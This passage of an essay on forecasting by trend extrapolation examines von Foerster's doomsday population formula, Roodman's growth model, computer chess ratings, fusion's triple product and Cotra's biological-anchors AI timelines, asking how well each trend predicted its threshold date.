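Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. The exponent is so close to 1 that it is easier to treat it as exactly 1, which makes the growth rate 1 divided by the number of years left. With 64 years left, the population grows at about 1.6% a year and takes 32 years to double. The next doubling takes 16 years, the one after that 8, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years. Yakovenko shows the same thing with a graph of 1/N, which falls in a straight line and so must reach zero at some date.

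An exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, so the date rule needs a threshold from outside the curve. With a hyperbola, infinity itself can serve as the threshold, and the curve passes every other large threshold at almost the same time. The formula gives 100 billion people at the beginning of 2025 and a trillion in September 2026. Assuming faster-than-exponential growth therefore strongly affects any forecast, including some recent forecasts of AGI, because uncertainty about the threshold then barely changes the predicted date.

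The doubt moves into the fit. If k is the exponent in the formula, then

years left = k / present growth rate

No logarithm reduces the effect of errors here. If the true growth rate is half the forecaster's figure, the wait is twice as long. World population grew by 2.1% in 1968, and with k = 0.99 that rate would make the population infinite 47 years later, in 2015. At half that rate, roughly the level of 2020, it would take 94 years.

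The exponent is hard to pin down because most of the data come from long before the date when the fitted curve reaches infinity. Moving that date from 2027 to 2047 lengthens the time remaining from the year 1000 by only 2%, and from 1900 by 16%. A slightly larger exponent can make up most of the difference, so only a few recent data points distinguish the two dates. Yakovenko cites a later analysis by Johansen and Sornette, who tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the infinite year and found best-fitting exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with an exponent of 1.17 and a date near 2100. Other researchers have reported exponents as low as 0.7, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025).

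The choice of period matters even more. Yakovenko fitted separate curves to the population before and after 1700, each nearly exponential at first and hyperbolic later. The curve for the later data reaches infinity in 2030, close to von Foerster's date, but the curve for the earlier data reaches it in 3130. The earlier curve conflicts with the claim in von Foerster's paper that Charlemagne would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence available to him. It also conflicts with Slate Star Codex's *1960*, which describes economic growth as having pointed to the early twenty-first century for all of human history, give or take a century or two. Population and output are different quantities, but they grew almost together before 1800, when most people lived close to subsistence. Whether old data agree with the modern date seems to depend heavily on whose estimates one uses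 and which curve one fits.

### When population left the curve

The date passed last November. The table compares the formula's values with world population. The population figures for 1975, 2000 and 2020 come from a smooth curve Yakovenko fitted to historical and World Bank data, so they may differ from the counted totals by a few per cent. The latest population figure is a round number from TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*.

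| Date | Formula, billions | Population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| Mid-August 2026 | about 700 | 8.3 |
| After 13 November 2026 | no value | 8.3 |

The last row has no value because the formula would require raising a negative number to a fractional power. One day before the formula breaks down, it gives about 62 trillion people, each with a little over two square metres of land.

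For decades the forecast looked accurate. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula came closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections did. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994.

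Published accounts date the formula's failure anywhere from the 1960s to around 2000. Much of the disagreement disappears once growth rates and totals are considered separately. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. In 1968 the formula implied growth of only 1.7%, so the population was growing faster than von Foerster's curve. From about 1980 the formula implied more than 2.1%, which actual growth no longer reached, but the total stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s. It was still above the curve when Umpleby's article appeared, although growth had been slowing for nearly twenty years. Someone who checked only the total would have noticed the failure about a quarter of a century after growth began to slow.

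The cause was that families began having fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), from a Hungarian news site, explains that population had grown so fast because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies let more children survive, not because people were having more of them. Family size fell once more children survived, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. IBTimes UK puts the global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought a cut of roughly that size was necessary to stop growth, and they had discussed taxing large families to achieve it. Population still grows because death rates have fallen too. The United Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

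The formula assumed that the growth rate would keep rising with population, which stopped being true at around 3.5 billion people. This happened without the Earth running out of food or space, the limits people usually raise against such curves. Nobody could have foreseen the change from the 24 population estimates, because it had hardly begun to affect the world total.

Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. If there are already 8.3 billion, the population has passed that peak more than three years early and is still growing. His curve fits the data closely from 1700 to 2023, but it does not reliably predict even the next few years.

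### A newer version with error bars

Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, revived the idea with better statistics. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, because he thought it measured the capacity to innovate better than population does. In inflation-adjusted dollars, his series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019.

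His model lets growth depend on the size of the economy but adds random shocks, so each run gives a different history. In one run the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it has not done so by 5000 CE. He fitted the model to the real series and ran it 10,000 times from 2019. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that it would never happen was 1 in 10^69.

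That last number shows how unreliable a model's confidence estimate can be. The calculation accounts for the randomness of history and uncertainty in the model's parameters but, as Roodman points out, not for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. Von Foerster's margin of error of 5.5 years left out the same possibility, and population growth was already close to its peak when he published it. Roodman's final version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), still has a median of 2047. He contrasts this with the view, which he calls reasonable given present conditions, that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

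Roodman's economic argument for acceleration assumes that output depends on labour, machines, skills and technology, and that a society invests part of its output in all of them. In his example, each input starts at 1 unit and yearly output is also 1. Over a generation, each input grows to 2. Doubling labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment is then four times as large, so in the next generation each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 9, to 36. Growth accelerates because a richer society can invest more in technology, and everyone can use a new idea at once. Standard growth models avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate no matter how much people invest in it, which Roodman finds implausible.

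He doesn't take the infinity literally, since the time new ideas take to spread is enough to keep output finite. When he added the depletion of natural resources to a version of the model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable and that another great acceleration is possible, most plausibly through AI. A commenter in the online discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* offered a simpler explanation, that fitting early growth and later failing is "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything".

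Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and comparing its range of forecasts with the next observation. If the model were right, the observations would be scattered evenly through those ranges. Instead, output was near the top of the range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and low in the range for all four observations since 1990. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model forecast from earlier data, and has grown more slowly than forecast in recent decades.

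In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson, who worked with Roodman, calculates how the recent shortfall in growth changes the forecast date. The model infers growth from the size of the economy and does not separately account for recent growth rates. Its median forecast for 2020 was 7% growth, but the world had averaged about 3.5% over the previous twenty years, and the richest economies about 2%. The model's median date for 30% annual growth was 2043. Forcing it to start from 3.5% moved this to about 2075, and starting from 2% moved it to about 2110 or later. Davidson would give the adjusted models more weight, though he does not claim they are better, since the recent period may have been unusually slow.

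The rule for years left gives much the same result. Roodman estimates that the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, which corresponds to k = 1.8. Output would then become infinite in 26 years if it is now growing at 7% a year, 52 years at 3.5% and 91 years at 2%. Most of the difference between an explosion in the 2040s and one in the next century comes from the disputed figure for today's growth rate.

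In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel considers most estimates of premodern growth extremely unreliable and argues that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. A one-off transition implies no future date. Roodman replied in the online discussion that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth rises in full proportion to size, whereas any lasting tendency for growth to rise with size, however weak, leads to infinity at a finite date. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help if the early figures are too poor to establish the tendency, and a weaker tendency puts the date further off. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, whose author had relied on the accelerating pattern in his own arguments, concludes only that the data fit that pattern reasonably but ambiguously.

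Davidson also objects that the feedback loop behind the acceleration no longer operates. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke in about 1880, when people began having fewer children even as they grew richer, the same change that later took world population off von Foerster's curve. Roodman's model extends the earlier growth as if the loop were still working. Davidson thinks advanced AI could restart it, because a richer economy could then build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. But this makes the model a poor way to date advanced AI, because its explosion in the 2040s depends on a loop that, on Davidson's account, would return only after such AI had arrived.

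## Computer chess and nuclear fusion: two thresholds known in advance

Stine knew of no vehicle that could reach infinite speed, and von Foerster's formula had no finite threshold. In computer chess and nuclear fusion, however, researchers knew roughly what threshold they had to reach. In each field they could measure progress with a single number, which by the early 1990s had risen steeply for decades. In chess, progress continued much as the trend suggested, and a computer beat the world champion in 1997. In fusion, the trend stopped just short of the threshold. The kind of reactor that had produced the trend has still not released as much energy as its operators put in to heat the fuel.

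### One scale for people and machines

Chess players have a rating on the Elo scale, which rises when they score better than expected against their opponents and falls when they score worse. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

expected share of the points = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 2200 as the usual mark of a master and 2500 as the requirement for the grandmaster title. Garry Kasparov, the world champion the machines had to beat, was the first player to pass 2800.

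A machine that plays rated opponents gets a rating the same way a human player does. The best human ratings changed little while the machines improved. Bobby Fischer's highest was 2785 and Kasparov's was 2851, so the threshold was a nearly fixed number on the same scale as the trend.

The best-known early forecast of computer chess came before there was any trend to extend. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in a 1957 lecture that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes their reasons, which were the speed of research and a handful of working programs, including one that could prove mathematical theorems and another that played a fair game of checkers. Simon and Newell gave no measure of chess strength, and the first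 complete chess program dates from about the same year.

Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, puts the machines of 1956 at a rating of 800, a beginner's level, though AI Impacts could not find his source (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). In the 1960s programs began to beat club players. In 1968, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*, the Scottish chess master David Levy bet Newell and another AI pioneer, John McCarthy, $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978. Levy, who had a rating of 2380, won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½.

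Cray Blitz and Belle earned master ratings in the early 1980s. HiTech passed a rating of 2400 in 1988, and Deep Thought soon reached 2552 after beating the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Moravec puts its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, at just over 2700 in 1997. By his figures, machines gained 1,900 points in 41 years, or about 46 a year, while Simon and Newell's forecast had required about 200 a year.

### What a doubling of speed was worth

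A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and judges the positions they lead to. Each move by one side is a *ply*. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had it play itself at different search depths and found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. *A short history of computer chess* says that searching one ply deeper requires about five times the speed, because every position leads to many more. A fivefold increase is about 2.3 doublings, so each doubling of speed added about 86 points.

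Moravec's totals yield nearly the same figure. He says the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew ten-millionfold over the period, which is 23 doublings for 1,900 points, or about 82 points per doubling. The agreement is partly luck, since the machines also gained from better software and from stored openings and endgames.

By these figures, the 1957 forecast required a gain of 200 points, or one more ply, every year for ten years. Search speed would have had to grow fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in all. Chess machines did get about ten million times faster, but it took them 40 years, because their speed doubled every 21 months instead of every five.

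In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. The chess prediction came true, but 30 years later than he had forecast.

### Forecasts with a trend

By 1989 a forecaster could do better with simple arithmetic. A chess rating is already roughly proportional to the logarithm of computing power, so the date rule needs no logarithm here, and the wait is the remaining points divided by the points gained per year. Machine ratings rose from 800 in 1956 to 2552 in 1989, or about 53 points a year. Kasparov was about 250 points ahead, so at that rate a machine would have caught him in a little under five years, around the end of 1993.

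Forecasts published at the time gave similar dates. The magazine Compute! (February 1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years. Kurzweil, in a book published the same year, predicted one by 1998. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* describes his general method as working out what would become possible as chips grew more powerful. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, so Adams's forecast was three years too early and Kurzweil's was right. Kasparov's own forecast was much worse. When asked whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, he said "No way", but Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Larsen ten months later.

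The people who built the machines disagreed. In a 1990 paper, HiTech's designer Hans Berliner and his colleagues warned that such projections had repeatedly proved too optimistic, and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The same year, Deep Thought's team projected that searching 14 or 15 plies, and much further along critical lines, would give a rating of 3400. Murray Campbell, who later helped build Deep Blue, co-wrote both papers.

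Regan says the outcome fell between the two. Moravec's chart shows ratings rising in a straight line to nearly 2700 for an improved Deep Thought that searched 11 plies. Deep Blue searched 13, which at 200 points a ply should have meant a rating of about 3100, but Moravec gives it only 2700 to 2750. If that is right, an extra ply was by then worth no more than about 25 points. The slowdown had little effect on the forecasts' accuracy because the machines were already close to Kasparov. If it had started at 2300, the last 500 points would have taken 20 more plies at about four years each, unless better software had helped.

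It probably would have. Regan describes a test in which a current chess program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster. In that test, ten years of better programming outweighed more than five doublings of hardware speed.

### When exactly did the machines win?

Deep Blue searched more than 200 million positions a second and beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). But six games is a small sample. If Deep Blue was rated 75 points below Kasparov, its expected score was about 2.4 out of six, and scoring 3½ would have been lucky but not extraordinary. AI Impacts also points out that the result does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

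Regan estimated playing strength from the quality of the moves instead of the results. The estimates for Deep Blue are 2915 for its 1996 match against Kasparov, which it lost 4 to 2, and 2850 for the 1997 rematch, which it won. Each has a margin of error of about 200 points, so they don't show that Deep Blue played worse in 1997, but nothing in the moves suggests that it overtook Kasparov between the two matches.

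The world champion Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with a computer in 2002, and Kasparov drew two in 2003. Kramnik lost 4 to 2 in 2006, the year AI Impacts says the best machine rating passed the best human rating, by 2902 to 2851. That comparison is shaky because the machine's rating comes from games against other machines, which Regan says do not connect to the human rating system. The date is therefore 1997 if one match is enough and about 2006 if the machine has to be reliably better, a gap of nine years even though the threshold is unusually clear.

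### What the win did not bring

Many people had expected a computer chess champion to be capable of more than chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a long-standing belief that playing chess well is a sign of general intelligence. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon hoped that work on chess would help with more significant problems. Simon and Newell expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future".

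Deep Blue could only play chess. Its designers reached the threshold with chips built to search chess positions and rules for judging them, which were no use for writing a letter or recognising a face. Fast search turned out to be an easier way to beat the champion than something like human reasoning, which in 1957 it was reasonable to think a program would need. The trend in chess ratings therefore predicted the date of the match fairly well, but not the arrival of general intelligence, which many people had assumed would come with a chess victory.

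Moravec thought Deep Blue's win over Kasparov was evidence about general intelligence. By his estimate, Deep Blue had about 3% of the processing power of a human brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency, and took this as support for his estimate of the whole brain's power, which Bostrom later used as his lower threshold. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were ten times as powerful as Moravec thought, Deep Blue would have had 0.3% of its power, and he could just as easily have called an efficiency of 0.3% plausible.

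The Christian Science Monitor cited the chess forecast as part of Kurzweil's "proven track record" and a reason to take his other predictions very seriously, including one that people would download their brains into computers by the 2030s. It is fair to credit him for the chess date, but that success gives much less support to his 2029 date for AGI, because AGI has no agreed rating to reach.

### The fusion triple product

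A fusion reactor heats deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until they become a plasma, a gas of charged particles. At high enough temperatures their nuclei fuse into helium and release energy. Wurzel (2019), in *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy*, explains that one number shows how close an experiment is to net power. This is the *triple product*:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

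The density is the number of ions (charged nuclei) per cubic metre. The confinement time is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it.

The British engineer J. D. Lawson worked out in 1955 how good a plasma has to be. One version of his criterion asks when fusion alone can keep the plasma hot. Let n be the density, T the temperature in units of energy and τ the confinement time. If half the ions are deuterium and half tritium, fusion heats each cubic metre at a rate of n²rE/4. Here r measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E is the energy of the helium nucleus from each reaction, which stays in the plasma. Each cubic metre holds 3nT of heat and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ. Ignoring what the plasma radiates away, heating matches the losses when

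n × τ = 12T / (r × E)

Multiplying both sides by T puts the triple product on the left and 12T²/(rE) on the right. Between about 120 and 230 million °C, r rises roughly as the square of the temperature, so the right-hand side hardly changes and a single number can serve as the threshold.

Physicists call this condition *ignition*. An easier target is *breakeven*, at which the fusion energy equals the energy used to heat the fuel. The gain, Q, is the ratio of fusion energy to heating energy, so breakeven means Q = 1.

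### Forty thousandfold in 26 years

Most of the early progress came from tokamaks, which hold the plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles the published results. The table shows some of them, with temperature in kiloelectronvolts (1 keV is about 11.6 million °C). The triple products for JET in 1997 and for SPARC are calculated from the other columns.

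| Tokamak | Year | Temperature, keV | Density, 10^19 per m³ | Confinement time, seconds | Triple product, 10^20 keV s/m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 (Soviet Union) | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.25 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| Alcator C (US) | 1984 | 1.5 | 150 | 0.052 | 1.2 |
| JET (Europe) | 1991 | 18.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| TFTR (US) | 1995 | 43 | 6.6 | 0.28 | 7.9 |
| JET | 1997 | 28 | 3.3 | 0.51 | 4.7 |
| JT-60U (Japan) | 1998 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 0.69 | 5.6 |
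| JET | 2023 | 7 | 9 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| SPARC (US) | 2027, planned | 20 | 40 | 0.77 | 62 |
| ITER (international) | 2039, planned | 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 74 |

In the 26 years between T-3 and TFTR, the triple product grew almost 40,000-fold. It doubled every 20 months, about as fast as the search speed of chess machines. FuseNet, a European network for fusion education, plots the triple product beside the progress of computer chips and says that a power plant needs only another factor of six.

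By the date rule, that should have been close. The planned level for ITER, a giant tokamak under construction in France, is 9.4 times TFTR's record. At one doubling every 20 months, somebody should have reached it around the middle of 2000. Breakeven should have come even sooner, because Wurzel and Hsu's line for Q = 1 lies at about 10 in the units of the last column, 27% above TFTR's record, or seven months of growth. Thirty years after that record, no tokamak has reached breakeven.

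JET came closest in 1997, when it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power with a gain of 0.67. Inference's *The Quest for Fusion Energy* titles its account of what followed "Magnetic Confinement Stagnation and Retreat". JET's experiments in 2021 and 2023 released more total energy than any before them because they ran for longer, but their gains were only 0.33 and 0.37. Wurzel and Hsu point out that these experiments were meant to prepare for ITER, not to set records for gain.

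The triple product was also a less clear measure than a chess rating. TFTR has the highest triple product of any tokamak but reached a gain of only about 0.3, according to *50 Years of Fusion Research* from PPPL, the Princeton laboratory that ran it. JET more than doubled that gain with a triple product 40% lower. TFTR's plasma was far hotter than the range in which the triple product is a good guide, and Wurzel and Hsu warn that extra temperature cannot make up for too little density or confinement. The laboratories also disagree about which machine holds the record, which ITER has credited to Japan's JT-60. Part of the reason may be that confinement time was calculated differently for TFTR than for JET and JT-60, whose figures Wurzel and Hsu had to convert.

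### Why the trend stopped

Growth had slowed well before the records ended, which a long average does not show. The triple product doubled every 14 months between 1969 and 1984, but only every four years between 1984 and 1995. A forecaster using the slower rate would have expected ITER's level in about 2008, still three decades too early.

The table suggests a physical reason. From T-3 to TFTR, temperature rose 143-fold, confinement time 93-fold and density only threefold. Nearly half of the growth, measured in doublings, therefore came from temperature, and by the 1990s the plasma was already hot enough. ITER's designers plan to run at less than half TFTR's temperature, so density times confinement time has to rise about 20-fold. They intend to get most of that increase by holding the heat for 3.7 seconds instead of 0.28.

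Holding heat for that long takes a much bigger machine or much stronger magnets. ITER is the bigger machine, and governments representing more than half the world's population are sharing it, partly because of its cost. The private company behind SPARC has chosen stronger magnets, which can hold a plasma four times as dense in a far smaller device. If SPARC works as planned in 2027, it will almost reach ITER's triple product 12 years earlier, and a large machine will seem less necessary than it did in the 1990s.

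Money also mattered. PPPL describes the 1973 oil embargo as an opportunity for fusion, amid calls for more energy research. The large tokamaks of the 1980s followed. But ITER's *Taking the Big Leap* recounts that TFTR closed in 1997 for budgetary reasons, although engineers who took it apart found that everything still looked very good. That November, just after JET's record, Physics World's *JET sets fusion record* (1997) reported that nobody had yet decided whether JET would continue beyond 1999.

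But more money for the existing machines would probably not have been enough. TFTR had largely met the goals its builders set in the 1970s, and JET ran until 2023 without beating its own earlier record for gain. Fusion scientists lacked money for the next machine, which was expensive because of the physics involved, and they could not wait for somebody else to make it cheaper.

ITER's dates show how slowly such a project moves. It was previously scheduled to burn deuterium and tritium in 2035, but the schedule announced in 2024 has research beginning in 2034 and the deuterium–tritium experiments in 2039. ITER is an experiment and will not supply electricity.

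### Breakeven by another route

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California ran the first controlled fusion experiment to pass breakeven, using lasers instead of magnetic confinement. The lasers fire at a small target, making the capsule of fuel inside implode. The fuel becomes so dense that much of it can fuse in the tiny fraction of a second before it flies apart.

On 5 December 2022, NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of 1.5. In April 2025, NIF reached a gain of 4.13, the highest that Wurzel and Hsu list. A forecaster who followed only the triple product would have missed this improvement, because fuel flies apart sooner once it ignites. NIF's best shots therefore have a lower triple product than some weaker ones.

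The result came long after people had expected fusion power. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, says that fusion's supporters had spent the previous sixty years promising it in thirty years' time, so the first promise was for about 1987. The US government built NIF mainly for research on nuclear weapons, so the result was not a delayed success for the energy programmes.

Breakeven is also far short of what a power station needs. The gain of 1.5 is measured against the energy the laser delivered, but the laser drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. With that laser, the reaction would need a gain of about 150 just to release as much energy as the laser consumed, before any losses in turning heat into electricity. More efficient lasers would lower that figure. A power station would also have to repeat the shot several times a second, whereas NIF had passed breakeven eight times by May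 2025. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) calls Lawson's criterion only one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion design becomes commercially viable.

### Who paid for the next doubling

Knowing the threshold made it possible to predict a sensible date in both fields. Simon and Newell didn't know it, so they had nothing to check their optimism against. But in 1995 the threshold for fusion was at least as well understood as the one for chess, and both fields were close to reaching theirs. The fields differed in what it took to keep the trend going.

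Chess programmers got most of their doublings in speed from an industry that was making faster chips for other customers. Even special-purpose chess hardware was cheap at first. Thompson and a colleague built Belle from chips worth about $20,000, and it searched 36 times as many positions a second as the supercomputers that other chess programs ran on. IBM spent much more on Deep Blue, but a world championship match was good publicity. The price of playing at that level then fell sharply. In 2009 a program on a pocket device scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament, and Regan estimates that it played at a rating of about 2905.

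Nobody outside fusion research needed a larger tokamak. Each new machine cost more than the last, and governments had to commit the money years before they saw a result, often after the energy crisis that had justified the previous machine was over. The graph of the triple product contained no information about those decisions. A forecaster in 1995 would have had to ask who would build the next machine, how much it would cost and whether governments still wanted it.

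AGI forecasts based on computing power rely partly on chips continuing to get cheaper for everyone, as they did for chess. But much of the recent growth in the computation used to train AI comes from companies spending more each year, which they cannot do indefinitely.

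## Biological anchors: dating AGI by computing power

The best-known forecast of AGI from computing power came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI with 2020 methods, and then when somebody could afford that much. Nobody had trained one, so she estimated the requirement by comparison with biology: the human brain, the genome, a human life and the whole of animal evolution.

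Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes transformative AI (TAI) as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Cotra pictured world economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. People usually compare her dates with forecasts of AGI, although a system could match skilled humans at most intellectual work some years before the economy grew that fast.

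### Six guesses at the threshold

Three of her six anchors start from the brain. Cotra put its speed at about 10^15 FLOP per second, with wide uncertainty, and gave the AI ten times as much to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. Judging by existing neural networks, a model running at that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. She then used the formula

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per training example × number of examples

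The number of training examples grows as the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8. Cotra called the seconds per example the effective horizon, which is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for learning a profession. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short (up to 17 minutes), medium (up to 12 days) and long (up to 32 years) ranges. With a horizon of about nine hours, in the middle of the medium range, her estimate of 3 × 10^34 FLOP implies about 10^14 training examples.

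| Anchor | Median requirement, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than evolution | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in 32 years, about 10^24 FLOP. That was only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra multiplied this estimate by 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned from about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. She also lowered the probability of any amount of computation that companies could already afford, since one of them would presumably have built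 the system by then. This raised the anchor's median to about 10^28 FLOP.

For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation that all nervous systems perform per second. She based her estimate of that computation on nematodes, tiny worms of which about 10^21 are alive at any time, each performing perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. She thought the total was probably more than enough. By her estimate, our ancestors together performed more computation in one second than was used to train AlphaStar, which was much more capable than the first jellyfish.

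The genome anchor assumes that training has to find only 750 million parameters, as many as the human genome has bytes, although each training example would last years. Cotra was sceptical because she calculated that, if this were true, somebody could have spent about $2 million to train a model the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games quickly. Nobody had managed it.

She assigned the weights by judgement and expected others to choose different ones. The last row caps her probability for this century at 90%, because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100 if it needed more computation than evolution used.

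### From a requirement to a year

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the framework treats computation as a key bottleneck, so a forecaster can ask when there will be enough of it instead of asking directly when the AI will exist. The threshold is measured in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra projected effective compute from three trends. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would increase the effective compute from each FLOP by about 30% a year.

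Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her estimates were "very much in flux".

A single threshold is enough to see where such dates come from. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so a requirement of 10^35, just above the medium-horizon anchor, was 12 orders of magnitude away. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2026, puts the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected at about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate

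12 / log10(3.6) = 21.6 years

and the gap closes in about 2042. If the threshold is three orders of magnitude higher or lower, the date moves by 5.4 years.

Cotra's median was ten years later than this because she didn't expect growth of 3.6-fold a year to last. From 2025, her three trends combine to give growth of only about 2.4-fold a year. In the early 2040s, spending reaches its ceiling and can then grow only as fast as the economy, so combined growth falls to about 1.8-fold a year. With both slowdowns, the same gap closes in about 2053. Her date therefore depended heavily on when growth would slow, which she could not have learned from the trend up to 2020.

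### What happened to the growth rate

Effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, according to a 2025 report card by John Crox, summarised by Astral Codex Ten, that uses figures for 2020 to 2025 from the research organisation Epoch AI. The computation used in training grew 3.6-fold a year, which happens to be the rate Cotra had expected for hardware, spending and algorithms combined. Better algorithms made that computation three times as effective each year.

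Cotra's 2020 forecasts of spending and prices were close, which is impressive because companies had not yet built the giant data centres. She left out the possibility that companies would train models for longer. Her largest mistake was to expect algorithms to improve by 30% a year when they improved by 200%. This error accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude.

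At 10.7-fold growth a year, the gap of 12 orders of magnitude closes in 11.7 years, in about 2032. A thousandfold error in the threshold would move that date by 2.9 years in either direction, compared with 5.4 years at the slower growth rate. The error in the growth rate had a larger effect, moving the date by ten years.

In 2023 Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that let AI speed up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. When Crox reran Davidson's model with the newer figures, it gave a date of about 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, and he finds it encouraging for forecasting that correcting two inputs turned an outdated forecast into a plausible one.

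The rerun, however, is a new forecast that has not yet come true. Events so far have tested the growth of the inputs but have hardly tested the threshold. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median around the beginning of 2025. No transformative AI followed, which was the outcome Cotra had thought likely. Effective compute would reach the short-horizon median in about 2028, the long-horizon one in 2035 and evolution's in 2037. If growth continued at this rate, most of her guesses would be tested within about a decade.

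A model's agreement with current opinion is also weak support for it, because a forecaster can stop adjusting the model once its answer looks sensible. If Cotra had used the correct figure for algorithms in 2020 and got a date in the early 2030s, she might have looked again at her other inputs.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with a clear score, and that nobody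 could work directly on a transformative task that no system had yet done.

Her argument was reasonable, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. Alexander thinks this is because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while there was much more room to improve at the frontier. He cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

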